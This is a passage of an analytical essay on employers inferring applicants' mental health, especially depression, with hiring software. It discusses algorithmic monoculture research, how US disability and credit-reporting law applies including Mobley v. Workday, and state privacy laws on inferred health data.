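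The argument for considering an applicant's mental health is strongest in jobs where one person's illness could kill others. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed a serious mental illness from the airline deliberately crashed his plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An airline that wants to know whether its pilots are fit to fly is not being prejudiced, and the law lets employers act on genuine safety risks in some cases.

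Even so, an average difference between groups is poor evidence about one person. In the invented example about employment gaps, 40% of the employer's hires with depression left within a year, compared with 20% of the others. Suppose that employer rejected everyone flagged by the Facebook model, which flags 22 people with depression and 92 without it. If the flag were otherwise unrelated to who leaves, about 24% of the 114 people rejected would have left within a year, compared with 21% of the rest.

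An employer could learn more from references, work samples and a conversation about the job, but better evidence of ability does not always help an applicant with a disability. Schwitter and colleagues describe an experiment in which good references and extra qualifications widened the gap between wheelchair users and other applicants. Ameri and colleagues also found a larger gap among experienced accountants. If employers were worried only about performance, stronger applications should have narrowed the gap.

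Employers may also rely on memories of particular people. *Mental illness stigma and employer evaluation in hiring* (2022) uses interviews with 20 employers from the Norwegian experiment to examine how they drew on past experience with employees who had a mental illness. One difficult case can easily influence an employer's view of the next applicant, but it is even weaker evidence about that applicant than a group average is.

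The Germanwings crash is a better argument for medical assessment than for inference from online behaviour. The co-pilot's flight school knew that he had been depressed before, and doctors had declared him unfit for work shortly before the crash, but the airline did not have their opinion. A score based on his posts would have been much weaker evidence than that opinion.

### Avoiding help

The crash also shows why people hide an illness. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot had probably feared losing his right to fly if he reported his condition. Even when an employer's rule is lawful and sensible, it can give people a reason to avoid doctors.

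Applicants for ordinary jobs have a similar reason not to disclose a mental illness. Schwitter and colleagues cite evidence that many people with invisible conditions avoid disclosing them when they apply for work. In Australia, *A nationally representative survey of the impact of discrimination* found that discrimination over mental health affected people most in a few areas of life, including finding and keeping a job. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that stigma and discrimination were worse than the mental health problem itself.

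Mental health inference could spread this fear from the doctor's office to private searches and chatbot conversations. Someone who believes that an employer might learn about hers may stop asking about her symptoms, even if no employer ever sees them. People who have told nobody else might be the most affected, since they have the most to keep private. These surveys did not measure whether fear of inference keeps people from seeking help, so this harm is plausible but undocumented.

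### Rejection by many employers at once

An applicant rejected by one employer has less hope that the next will judge her differently if both use the same vendor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through pymetrics, a hiring software company. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, planning and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how other people played, and used it to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The company stored each person's results and reused them for applications over the next 330 days.

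Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so roughly 3% of these people would have been turned down for all four if the decisions had been unrelated. Of those who applied for ten positions, the models turned down 4% for all ten, which is also more than chance would predict. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies.

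The data did not record anyone's health, so it can't show whether people with depression were among those repeatedly rejected. A link is possible, since depression can impair concentration and some of the games measured processing speed. Most of the repeated rejection came from models that were similar but not identical. In a simulation with 939 applicants, each would have been recommended by at least 52 of 495 models. An applicant could therefore get a recommendation by applying widely enough, but some would need many more applications than others.

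Using different vendors may not solve the problem either. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten language models from different companies, before and after the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. This training raised the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. The study varied applicants' race, gender and age, but not their health.

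*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics exaggerate the danger of employers sharing an algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. An applicant who narrowly misses one job may also be the next employer's first choice, because the best candidate has already been hired.

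Their argument holds for the total, but not for people whom the shared algorithm consistently ranks low. Suppose five employers each use a personality test that 43% of applicants with depression fail, which is the more cautious estimate for emotional stability. About 1.5% of these applicants would fail all five tests if the results were unrelated, but 43% would if the employers shared one score and one pass mark. The share for real tests would fall in between, since people tend to score similarly on different tests of emotional stability.

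Kyle Behm was in roughly this position when several employers that used similar tests turned him down. Hedden and Raghavan point out, however, that bias in a single shared algorithm is easier to find and correct than bias spread across many systems.

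## When hiring on such an inference breaks the law, and when it does not

An American employer with at least 15 employees usually breaks federal law if it rejects a qualified applicant because it believes she is depressed. This holds even if the belief came from software and is wrong. The law protects her much less if the software only forecasts an illness, if the employer is very small, or if she never finds out why she was rejected.

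Two federal statutes matter most. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) limits what employers may ask about an applicant's health and how they may use the answer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates reports on applicants that outside firms give employers.

### Whom the ADA protects

The ADA's main employment rules apply to employers with 15 or more employees. They protect people whose physical or mental impairment substantially limits a major life activity, such as sleeping or concentrating, and people with a history of such an impairment. An illness that comes and goes counts if it is limiting when active. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA against private employers, lists major depression in its regulations among the conditions that should easily qualify. Generalised anxiety disorder and ADHD are not listed but can also qualify.

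The applicant must also be able to do the essential parts of the job, with a reasonable accommodation if she needs one. The woman who has been depressed since the spring would probably meet both conditions. She doesn't need to have been diagnosed already, although she would probably need a clinician's evidence in a lawsuit.

The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* explains that an employer may violate the ADA by using another company's discriminatory hiring tool, even if the employer did not mean to discriminate.

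### Health questions before a job offer

Before making an offer, an employer may not ask an applicant whether she has a disability or give her a medical examination, but it may ask whether she can do particular tasks. After a conditional offer, it may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take one. This order helps applicants prove why they were rejected, because someone who loses an offer just after a medical examination can reasonably suspect that the results were the reason.

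In guidance from 1995, the EEOC said that an employer may not ask a third party anything about an applicant that it couldn't ask her directly. A recruiter who asked a data broker for an applicant's depression score before a job offer would therefore be making an unlawful inquiry, at least in the EEOC's view. It is less clear whether running a model on her public posts is an inquiry, since the recruiter hasn't asked anyone anything. A recruiter who happens to see a post about depression has a stronger argument that there was no inquiry, but rejecting the applicant because of the post would still be discrimination.

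Some federal appeals courts let applicants sue over an unlawful medical question even if they have no disability. That could help people whom a model has wrongly flagged.

The UK has a similar rule. Under section 60 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer of any size must not ask about an applicant's health before offering work, with exceptions such as arranging adjustments to an interview or checking that she can do something intrinsic to the job. Only the Equality and Human Rights Commission can enforce the ban on asking, so an applicant can't sue over the question itself. But if she claims that the employer rejected her because of her answer, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. American law doesn't shift the burden of proof in this way. The British rule has the same weakness as the American one, because it bans asking about health, and an employer that can infer a condition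 with a model may not need to ask.

### When a test is a medical examination

The leading case on personality tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, which a federal appeal court in Chicago decided in 2005. Rent-A-Center, a furniture and appliance rental chain, made employees who wanted promotion take tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists use to help diagnose mental illness. The company argued that no psychologist had interpreted the results and that it had scored the answers for vocational purposes, to measure personality.

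The court ruled that the MMPI was a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and using it hurt the prospects of people with a mental illness. For example, a high score on the paranoia scale could count against an employee, regardless of how the company described the scoring.

A score from a model trained to predict PHQ-9 totals would be hard to defend under that reasoning, because its makers designed it to reveal depression. Calling it "resilience" or "engagement" would not change that. A vendor could still argue that analyzing old posts with software does not examine anyone. *Karraker* doesn't settle this point, because the employees in that case took a test.

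Ordinary personality tests carry less legal risk. Under the EEOC's guidance, a test designed and used to measure only things like honesty, tastes and habits is not medical. An "emotional stability" scale falls between such a test and the MMPI, a clinical test, because it is closely linked with depression. A lawyer would want to know where the questions came from and whether the publisher also sells a clinical version. The ACLU's complaint about Emotify relies on a similar comparison with clinical tests.

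### People whom an employer wrongly believes to be ill

The ADA also protects people whom an employer "regards as" disabled. Since Congress amended the law in 2008, an applicant only has to show that the employer rejected her because of an impairment it believed she had. She doesn't have to show that the impairment exists, or that the employer thought it would limit her. The rule doesn't cover impairments that are both minor and expected to last six months or less.

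This rule covers many of the mistakes that mental health models make. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the Facebook model wrongly flagged 92 people. If an employer took those flags to mean depression and rejected all 92, those who were qualified for the job would each have a claim without having to prove an illness.

The law is harder to apply when a report gives a proxy for a mental health condition instead of naming one. The EEOC has long distinguished impairments from traits such as irritability. A recruiter who rejects someone because a report calls her "unstable" can say he thought she had a difficult personality, not an illness. Whether a jury believed him might depend on what the vendor had told him the score measured. Horiuchi's proposal to regulate scores according to how customers use them would make such cases easier to decide, because the score's label would no longer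 matter.

### Criteria that screen out disabled people

An employer can also break the law without believing anything about an applicant's health. The ADA's version of the disparate impact rule bans tests and other selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, people with disabilities, unless the employer shows that the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

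The Department of Justice gives an example close to Tufekci's question about hiring software, a tool that compares applicants with an employer's current successful employees. Employers have historically excluded disabled people from many jobs, so few of those employees may be disabled, and the comparison can put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The department advises employers to examine their tools before using them and regularly afterwards, and warns that a tool may affect people differently depending on their disability. A vendor's test on blind applicants therefore doesn't show how its software treats applicants with depression.

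The ban covers criteria that screen out "an individual" with a disability as well as those that screen out a group. An applicant with depression might therefore win by showing that her illness caused the employment gap for which the software rejected her, without statistics about other applicants. This helps her a lot, because hardly any employer has data on which applicants were depressed.

### The safety defence

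An employer may turn down someone who would pose a "direct threat," a significant risk to health or safety that no reasonable accommodation would remove. The EEOC's regulations require an individual assessment based on current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. The employer must consider how long the risk would last and how serious, likely and imminent the harm would be.

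A depression score provides no information about most of these points. Even for a bus driver, a flag that is right one time in five is not an individual assessment of how safely that person drives. Employers in safety-critical industries can do better by ordering a medical examination after a conditional job offer. Other federal rules may require such an examination, as they do for airline pilots.

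### When a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers more than credit. It defines a consumer report as any communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that is used, expected to be used or collected to help decide eligibility for things like credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

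In 2011, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated a company that checked applicants' social media as a consumer reporting agency. In 2012, the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Spokeo's terms of use barred customers from using the profiles for hiring, but the FTC alleged that Spokeo did nothing to make sure they complied. Acxiom's contracts contain a similar ban, and the Spokeo case suggests that such a ban protects a broker only if the broker enforces it.

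If a report is a consumer report, the employer must notify the applicant in a separate document, get her written permission, and give her a copy and a summary of her rights before rejecting her because of it. The agency that supplies the report must follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible, and must investigate if the applicant disputes it. An agency would struggle to show that it had met the accuracy requirement if it sold a depression score that was right about only 20% of the people it flagged.

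The FCRA also bars an agency from including medical information in a report for an employer unless the information is relevant to the job and the applicant has given specific written consent that describes how it will be used. The definition covers a person's "past, present, or future" mental health, so a forecast can count, but only if the information comes from a health care provider or from the person herself. A score based on her own posts or chats arguably comes from her, while one based on her neighbourhood and shopping might not. The definition was written before anyone sold such scores, and a court could rule either way.

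The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover an employer that runs its own model on applications or looks people up online itself, because no outside agency supplies a report. It is also unclear how the law applies to a vendor that provides software but says it only processes the employer's data.

*Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, could help settle how the law treats software vendors. Erin Kistler and another applicant argue that Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants, is a consumer reporting agency. According to HR Dive (2026), they allege that Eightfold collected personal information from unverified outside sources and used it to rank people by their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that applicants share or its customers provide.

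The claim concerns secrecy and accuracy, not mental health. But if the applicants win, people could demand to see and correct scores like these, whatever the scores measure. An applicant marked down for a gap in her CV might then learn about it before the employer decides.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday over its hiring software. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), an order by Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California, describes his allegations. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time, and that he applied for one of them at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

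Many of the applications required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test. Mobley argues that these tests are likely to reveal mental health disorders, and that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on them. His argument is very similar to the concern about emotional stability tests, although his complaint also covers race and age.

Workday replied that it only sells software and is not an employer. In July 2024, Judge Lin ruled that the company could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. She let the disparate impact claims over race, age and disability continue, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination by race and age. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Workday's tests disadvantage anybody.

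Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, brought a disability claim that deals more directly with proxies. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin dismissed her claim in March 2026 because it contained no facts about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs then added an allegation that the software used signs that often accompany illness, such as gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

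Judge Lin let the new version proceed in June. According to the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she decided, over Workday's objection, that the plaintiffs were allowed at that point to add their allegations that Workday flags proxies for disability. She did not decide whether a learned proxy for illness violates the ADA. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, presented the ruling more broadly, as a refusal to dismiss the claim.

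Workday says that its AI recruiting tools are not trained to use, or even identify, protected characteristics such as disability. That may be true, but it doesn't fully answer the plaintiffs, because software can score applicants lower for the effects of an illness, such as the CV gaps in the worked example, without identifying the illness.

#### The November 2026 filings

The plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants, including a disability class. Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people whom Judge Lin had provisionally allowed to join the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It argues that each employer chooses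 which features to switch on and makes its own hiring decisions, so a court would have to examine each job separately.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. Workday cites this as a reason to break up the group. It also shows that applicants can't tell from the outcome alone whether software played a part.

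Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had handed over did not include applicants' ages. This problem could be worse for a disability class, since an employer can often estimate someone's age from a graduation date, but a CV rarely reveals depression. The class members would also have many different conditions, and the same software could affect them in different ways.

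According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a judge ruled on June 1, 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The plaintiffs will therefore not see this evidence. The ruling may encourage vendors to test their products, since the results are less likely to be used against them. But it also lets a vendor say publicly that it tests its tools rigorously while withholding the results from the applicants who are suing it.

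The hearing on both motions is set for March 9, 2027, four years after Mobley first sued. No court has yet decided whether the software treated him unfairly.

### The federal government's retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency relied on its own AI guidance, which it has since deleted. One of the deleted documents explained how the ADA applies to hiring software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also withdrew a 2024 circular in which it said the FCRA can cover algorithmic scores of workers.

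These withdrawals did not change either statute. The Department of Justice's guidance on hiring algorithms, which is informal and has no legal force, still refers readers to the EEOC document. Employers and applicants have lost an official explanation of the rules and may be less confident that anyone will enforce them.

A more serious change came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued.

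In the office's view, an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that this specific practice caused the disparity and that another would work equally well with less disparate impact. Aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.

The opinion does not mention the ADA, and its main argument does not easily apply to it. In a footnote, the office set aside age discrimination law because courts do not give age the special constitutional scrutiny they give race. The Supreme Court has not given disability that scrutiny either. The ADA also has a firmer basis for such claims, because the law Congress originally passed banned criteria that screen out disabled people.

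The opinion could still weaken disability claims in practice. Both statutes let an employer defend a test as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and employers will probably argue that this phrase means the same thing in both. If courts accepted the office's loose reading for the ADA, an employer could defend almost any personality test by saying that calm people are pleasant to work with. Some employers may also stop testing their tools for unintentional bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates their decisions about whether to continue.

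Applicants can still sue. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the DOJ opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims, and courts don't have to follow it. But the EEOC was already moving away from disparate impact cases, and the law firm Jackson Lewis expects the opinion to reinforce that. An applicant screened out by a learned proxy will probably have to pay a lawyer herself or find one who will work for a share of any award.

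### State rules on AI in hiring

In California, regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decisions. Under these rules, a game or puzzle that is likely to reveal a disability can be an unlawful medical inquiry. Employers must also keep records of automated decisions for four years, which would help an applicant who learned only later that software had rejected her.

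California law may also help people who live elsewhere. In the June 2026 ruling, Judge Lin held that applicants outside the state could use it against Workday, because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman and colleagues add that Workday can be directly liable under California law for its own conduct, even if its customers are not. Many large technology companies are based in California, so the ruling could matter to applicants across the country.

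California's governor vetoed SB 7, a broader bill on automated decisions at work, in October 2025. The outcome of SB 947, a later bill in the same area, is also worth checking for any California case.

Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, and has required them to tell applicants when they use AI. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026), who calls it the strictest such provision in any state in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. It may change less than that suggests, because federal law already makes employers responsible for the tools they use. Colorado passed a law that would require employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but the legislature had already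 postponed it once before its planned start in June 2026, so Colorado's current position needs checking.

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known local rule, is one of the least useful here because the yearly bias audit it requires for some automated hiring tools covers only sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could pass the audit while rejecting most applicants with depression. Mills adds that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

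### Five cases

The table applies these rules to five situations that the applicant with undisclosed depression might face. It separates cases the law does not cover from those in which she has a claim but would struggle to prove it.

| Case | Position under federal law | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The employer buys a label saying that she is depressed | Rejecting her for it is unlawful | Proof |
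| Software predicts that she will become depressed | Rejecting her for it is probably lawful, but obtaining the prediction may not be | No clear federal ban |
| Software has learned a proxy that nobody labelled | Unlawful if it screens her out and the employer can't justify it | Proof |
| The employer has fewer than 15 employees, or wants a contractor | The ADA does not apply | No federal disability law |
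| She never learns why she was rejected | Depends on the reason | Proof and deadlines |

#### A bought label

The clearest case is one in which an employer gets a mental health label for an applicant from a data broker. If the employer asks for the label before making an offer, it probably makes an unlawful medical inquiry. If it then rejects her because of the label, it regards her as disabled, whether or not the label is correct. The broker may also violate the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) by supplying medical information without her specific consent, and the employer may violate it by not telling her about the report.

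A discrimination claim is weaker when the label is less explicit. A sleep score from a marketing file isn't obviously about an impairment, and an employer could say it was looking for alert workers. The FCRA would probably still require notice if the broker knew or expected that the employer would use the score in hiring.

Proving such a case would be easier for an investigator who can see the employer's purchases than for the applicant.

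#### A predicted depression

Ronald Shell applied for a job in 2010 at a Chicago railyard where he had worked for 33 years under a different company. BNSF Railway made him a conditional offer, gave him a medical examination, and then turned him down because his body-mass index was 47.5. He did not have sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease, but BNSF feared that he might develop one of them and suddenly fall ill while operating heavy equipment.

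In *Shell v. BNSF* (2019), a federal appeal court ruled against a job applicant whom the railway had rejected because of his risk of future illness. The ADA protects someone whom an employer regards as "having" an impairment, and the court read that word as referring to the present. Several other appeal courts have taken a similar view. An employer that rejected a healthy applicant because software estimated a 40% chance that she would develop depression within two years would probably win on the same reasoning.

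Sharona Hoffman, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, has proposed closing this gap by amending the ADA to also protect people whom an employer thinks likely to develop an impairment. There is a precedent in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars employers from rejecting a healthy applicant because of a genetic test or her family's medical history. This precedent weakens the objection that the amendment would protect almost the whole population because everyone has some chance of becoming ill. An employer that rejects an applicant because her mother had depression breaks the 2008 law, but one that rejects her because of a forecast from her late-night phone use may not. It is hard to see why she deserves less protection in the second case, especially as the forecast may be less accurate.

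An applicant might still have two arguments, the first about timing. BNSF examined Shell after a conditional offer, when the law allows medical examinations. Testing an applicant's mental health before an offer could be unlawful even if the employer only wanted to predict future illness, because the ban on medical examinations at that stage protects all applicants.

The second argument is that the software may be detecting an existing illness. Eichstaedt and colleagues acknowledged that some of the patients whose depression their model "predicted" were probably already ill. A lawyer could argue that a forecast based on someone's current sadness and sleeplessness is a belief about her present health, whatever the vendor calls it. Neither argument has a clear precedent in a case about software.

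State law can go further. California also protects people whom an employer treats as having a condition that has no disabling effect now but may become a disability. That would cover someone with mild symptoms that might get worse, but it might not cover someone the employer believes is entirely well today.

#### A learned proxy

In the earlier example, software that rejected everyone with an employment gap turned away 40% of applicants with depression and 15% of the rest. The ADA covers this kind of criterion. A qualified applicant whose depression caused her gap could claim that the rule screened her out, and the employer would have to justify the rule.

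The employer would point out that 24% of past hires with a gap left within a year, compared with 21% of the others. Such a small difference is a weak reason to reject anyone under the usual reading of business necessity, but it might be enough under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading. The outcome could therefore depend on which reading a court applied to the ADA.

Most of the people rejected for a gap did not have depression. They would generally have no claim under the ADA, because the software did not screen them out over a disability and the employer never thought they had one. So a rule that unlawfully rejects an applicant with depression may still lawfully reject someone who was caring for a parent.

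An applicant would first need to learn that the software penalises gaps. If the vendor has tested for bias through its lawyers, the privilege ruling suggests she may not be able to see the results.

#### Small employers and contractors

The ADA doesn't apply to companies with fewer than 15 employees, so they can openly reject someone for being depressed without violating it. Ameri and colleagues found the largest gap in callbacks at small private companies that the ADA doesn't cover, so this exemption may matter a good deal in practice.

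State laws often cover employers that are too small for the Americans with Disabilities Act, but protection depends on where the job is. California's employment discrimination law applies to employers with at least five employees, and Illinois's to those with at least one. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has no minimum employer size, so even a company with two employees needs an applicant's permission before it gets a consumer report on her.

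The ADA's employment rules also generally exclude independent contractors. A delivery platform of any size might therefore face no federal disability claim for rejecting a driver because of a depression score. Some state laws protect contractors, and courts disagree about whether the FCRA's employment rules cover them. In the UK, the Equality Act covers many people who contract to do work personally, so it would leave out fewer contractors.

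#### An applicant who never learns why

Even if the rejection was illegal, the applicant may have no remedy. She usually has 180 days after the rejection to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 days in states with their own enforcement agency. If she first hears about the software two years later, she may be too late to file.

The FCRA gives her longer to sue, allowing two years from when she discovers a violation but no more than five years from when it happened. But an employer that secretly bought a report is unlikely to have sent her the notice that would reveal the purchase. Some plaintiffs also struggle to show that a missing notice harmed them. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports a ruling that people who sue under the FCRA in California's state courts need not show a concrete injury, although the state's appeal courts disagree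 on this.

### Is existing law enough?

One view is that existing law is enough, and there is a good case for it. The ADA bans discrimination whatever tool an employer uses. Judge Lin held under existing law that a software vendor could be liable, and the rule on people regarded as disabled already covers false labels. Horvitz and Mulligan made a similar point in 2015, although they noted that the law did not cover a mere predisposition. New rules written for particular software can go out of date quickly, and may discourage employers from using tools that are fairer than the managers they replace.

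This view is mostly right about labels that mark an applicant as currently ill. It is wrong about forecasts of illness, where *Shell* leaves a gap, and about small employers in states with weak laws. Hoffman's amendment would deal with forecasts but not with small employers.

Neither change would do much for an applicant who can't find out what happened. Discrimination law relies largely on complaints from people who were treated unfairly, and that works badly when the unfair treatment looks exactly like an ordinary rejection. Defenders of existing law can point out that this problem is not new, since managers have never had to admit why they disliked someone. But one hidden score can affect applicants to hundreds of employers, while a manager's private prejudice affects the applicants he sees. Software can also keep a record of how it scored each applicant, which a prejudiced manager does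 not. The evidence an applicant needs may therefore exist, but the vendor or employer that holds it has no general duty under federal law to show it to her unless she sues.

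## Whether the inference itself may be made and sold

Disability law mostly helps an applicant after an employer has rejected her. Privacy law could help earlier, by stopping a company from inferring that she is depressed or from selling that inference. To do so, a law has to cover conditions that no doctor has recorded, protect job applicants, and restrict sales. The table compares the main American and European laws on these points.

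| Law | Covers an inferred condition | Covers job applicants | Effect on a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US medical privacy law) | Only if a health care organisation or its contractor holds it | Only as patients | Needs the patient's permission |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | Case by case | Yes | Unlawful if unfair or deceptive |
| Washington's health data law | Yes | Unclear | Needs signed permission that names the buyer |
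| California's privacy law | Yes | Yes | Lawful until the person objects |
| Maryland's privacy law | If the company uses the data to identify someone's health | Unclear | Banned |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Usually | Yes | Unlawful without explicit consent or another exception |
| AI Act (EU) | Its ban on emotion recognition misses text | Yes | No rule on selling labels |

### Why HIPAA seldom applies

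The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) opens with a finding that the state's residents expect laws like HIPAA to protect their health data, although HIPAA covers only data collected by certain health care organisations, mainly providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them.

If a job applicant tells her psychiatrist that she can no longer concentrate, HIPAA requires the psychiatrist to keep that confidential. If she types the same words to a general-purpose chatbot, HIPAA usually doesn't apply, because the chatbot company neither treats nor insures her. HIPAA also doesn't apply to a social network that infers depression from her posts, or to an employer that files the resulting score with her application.

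HIPAA limits the trade in medical records, as one of the brokers in Kim's study acknowledged, but it generally does not limit the sale of scores inferred from other data. Protecting only the records may make inferences more attractive to buyers, since inferences are easier to get.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most American companies, whether or not they provide health care. Its cases against BetterHelp, Cerebral and GoodRx relied heavily on promises of privacy that the companies had allegedly broken. A broker that has promised nothing, or whose privacy policy describes its scores, is harder to accuse of deception.

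To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must establish that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that Gravy Analytics, a location data company, had unfairly sold conclusions about people's health, religion and politics that it had drawn from their movements. The FTC could make the same claim against a company that sold depression scores inferred from phone use. But Gravy settled, so no court ruled on the theory, and new commissioners could drop it.

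The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the FTC Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. GoodRx paid a penalty because the agency also accused it of breaking the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires certain health apps and similar services to tell users about unauthorised disclosures. The FTC has said this rule can cover health information inferred from data such as purchases and location, but the rule does not apply to ordinary data brokers. Individuals cannot sue under the Act.

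Another federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, planned a rule to regulate data brokers but withdrew it. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Regulate Data Brokers* (2026) describes the withdrawal as an opportunity for states to act.

### Washington's law on inferred health data

Washington's My Health, My Data Act is the American law that deals most directly with mental health inference. Its drafters explicitly set out to protect health data that HIPAA leaves out, according to Slater, Lamont and Rice (2023) in *The Washington State 'My Health, My Data' Act*. The act covers information that identifies a person's "past, present, or future physical or mental health status." Its examples of such information include health data that a company extrapolates from nonhealth information, for instance by machine learning.

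The act also treats inferring health data as a way of collecting it. A company needs a Washington resident's consent before running a depression model on her late-night phone use, unless she has asked for a service that requires the inference. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Because the act's definition of health data includes future health, it also covers forecasts, which the ADA mostly does not. It probably covers false labels too, since it applies to information that a company processes to "associate" someone with a condition.

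To sell the label, a company needs the person's signature on a separate document that names the buyer and describes how the buyer will use the data. The permission expires after a year, and the company can't refuse service to someone who won't sign. Few people would sign, so the requirement is close to a ban. The seller and buyer must also keep the signed document for six years, so an investigator who finds a purchased label can ask the buyer to show that document.

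The act is much less clear about hiring. It protects people acting in an individual or household context and excludes anyone "acting in an employment context," but it doesn't specify whether applying for a job counts. An applicant who scrolls through her phone at 3 a.m. is acting in a household context, so the act should cover a broker that infers depression from records of that scrolling. An employer that infers it from her answers in a job application has a stronger argument that the act doesn't apply. An employer that infers it from her private posts has a weaker argument than that, but a stronger one than the broker.

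The act also excludes information that people have lawfully made available to the general public, and a firm that analyses public posts might rely on this. The applicant could reply that she published only the posts, not the inference drawn from them. Another exclusion covers information governed by the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), so a screening firm that complies with that law may be exempt.

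The Washington State Board of Nursing's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025) explains that any violation of the My Health My Data Act automatically violates the state's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can sue, and so can individuals who show an injury to their business or property. People can also ask a company for a list of everyone to whom it has sold or given their health data. That list could reveal a sale to an employer, but a person would need to know which company to ask.

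### Maryland's ban on sales

Maryland has a stricter rule on sales but a narrower definition of health data. Its privacy law bans the sale of sensitive data without exceptions, according to JD Supra's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* (2024), so selling a depression label would be unlawful even with the person's signed consent. Hunton's *Maryland Legislature Passes State Privacy Bill with Robust Requirements* reports that a sale includes any exchange for money or "other valuable consideration," so a broker could not avoid the ban by trading labels for other data. The law took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 1, 2026.

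Under Maryland's law, health data counts as sensitive only if the company uses it to identify someone's health status, according to Davis+Gilbert's *The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act* (2024). A broker that sells a list called "Anxiety Sufferers" is plainly doing that. A broker that sells a sleep score can say the score measures only sleep, even if the buyer treats it as a sign of depression. Washington's law has no such requirement.

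McDermott Will & Emery's *Maryland Passes Its Own Consumer Data Privacy Law* notes that Maryland also excludes people acting in an employment context. This creates the same uncertainty about applicants as in Washington. Virginia's law is narrower still. It requires permission to process a "mental or physical health diagnosis," according to Consumer Reports' *Companies Continue to Share Health Data* (2024). A broker could argue that a 70% likelihood of depression is not a diagnosis.

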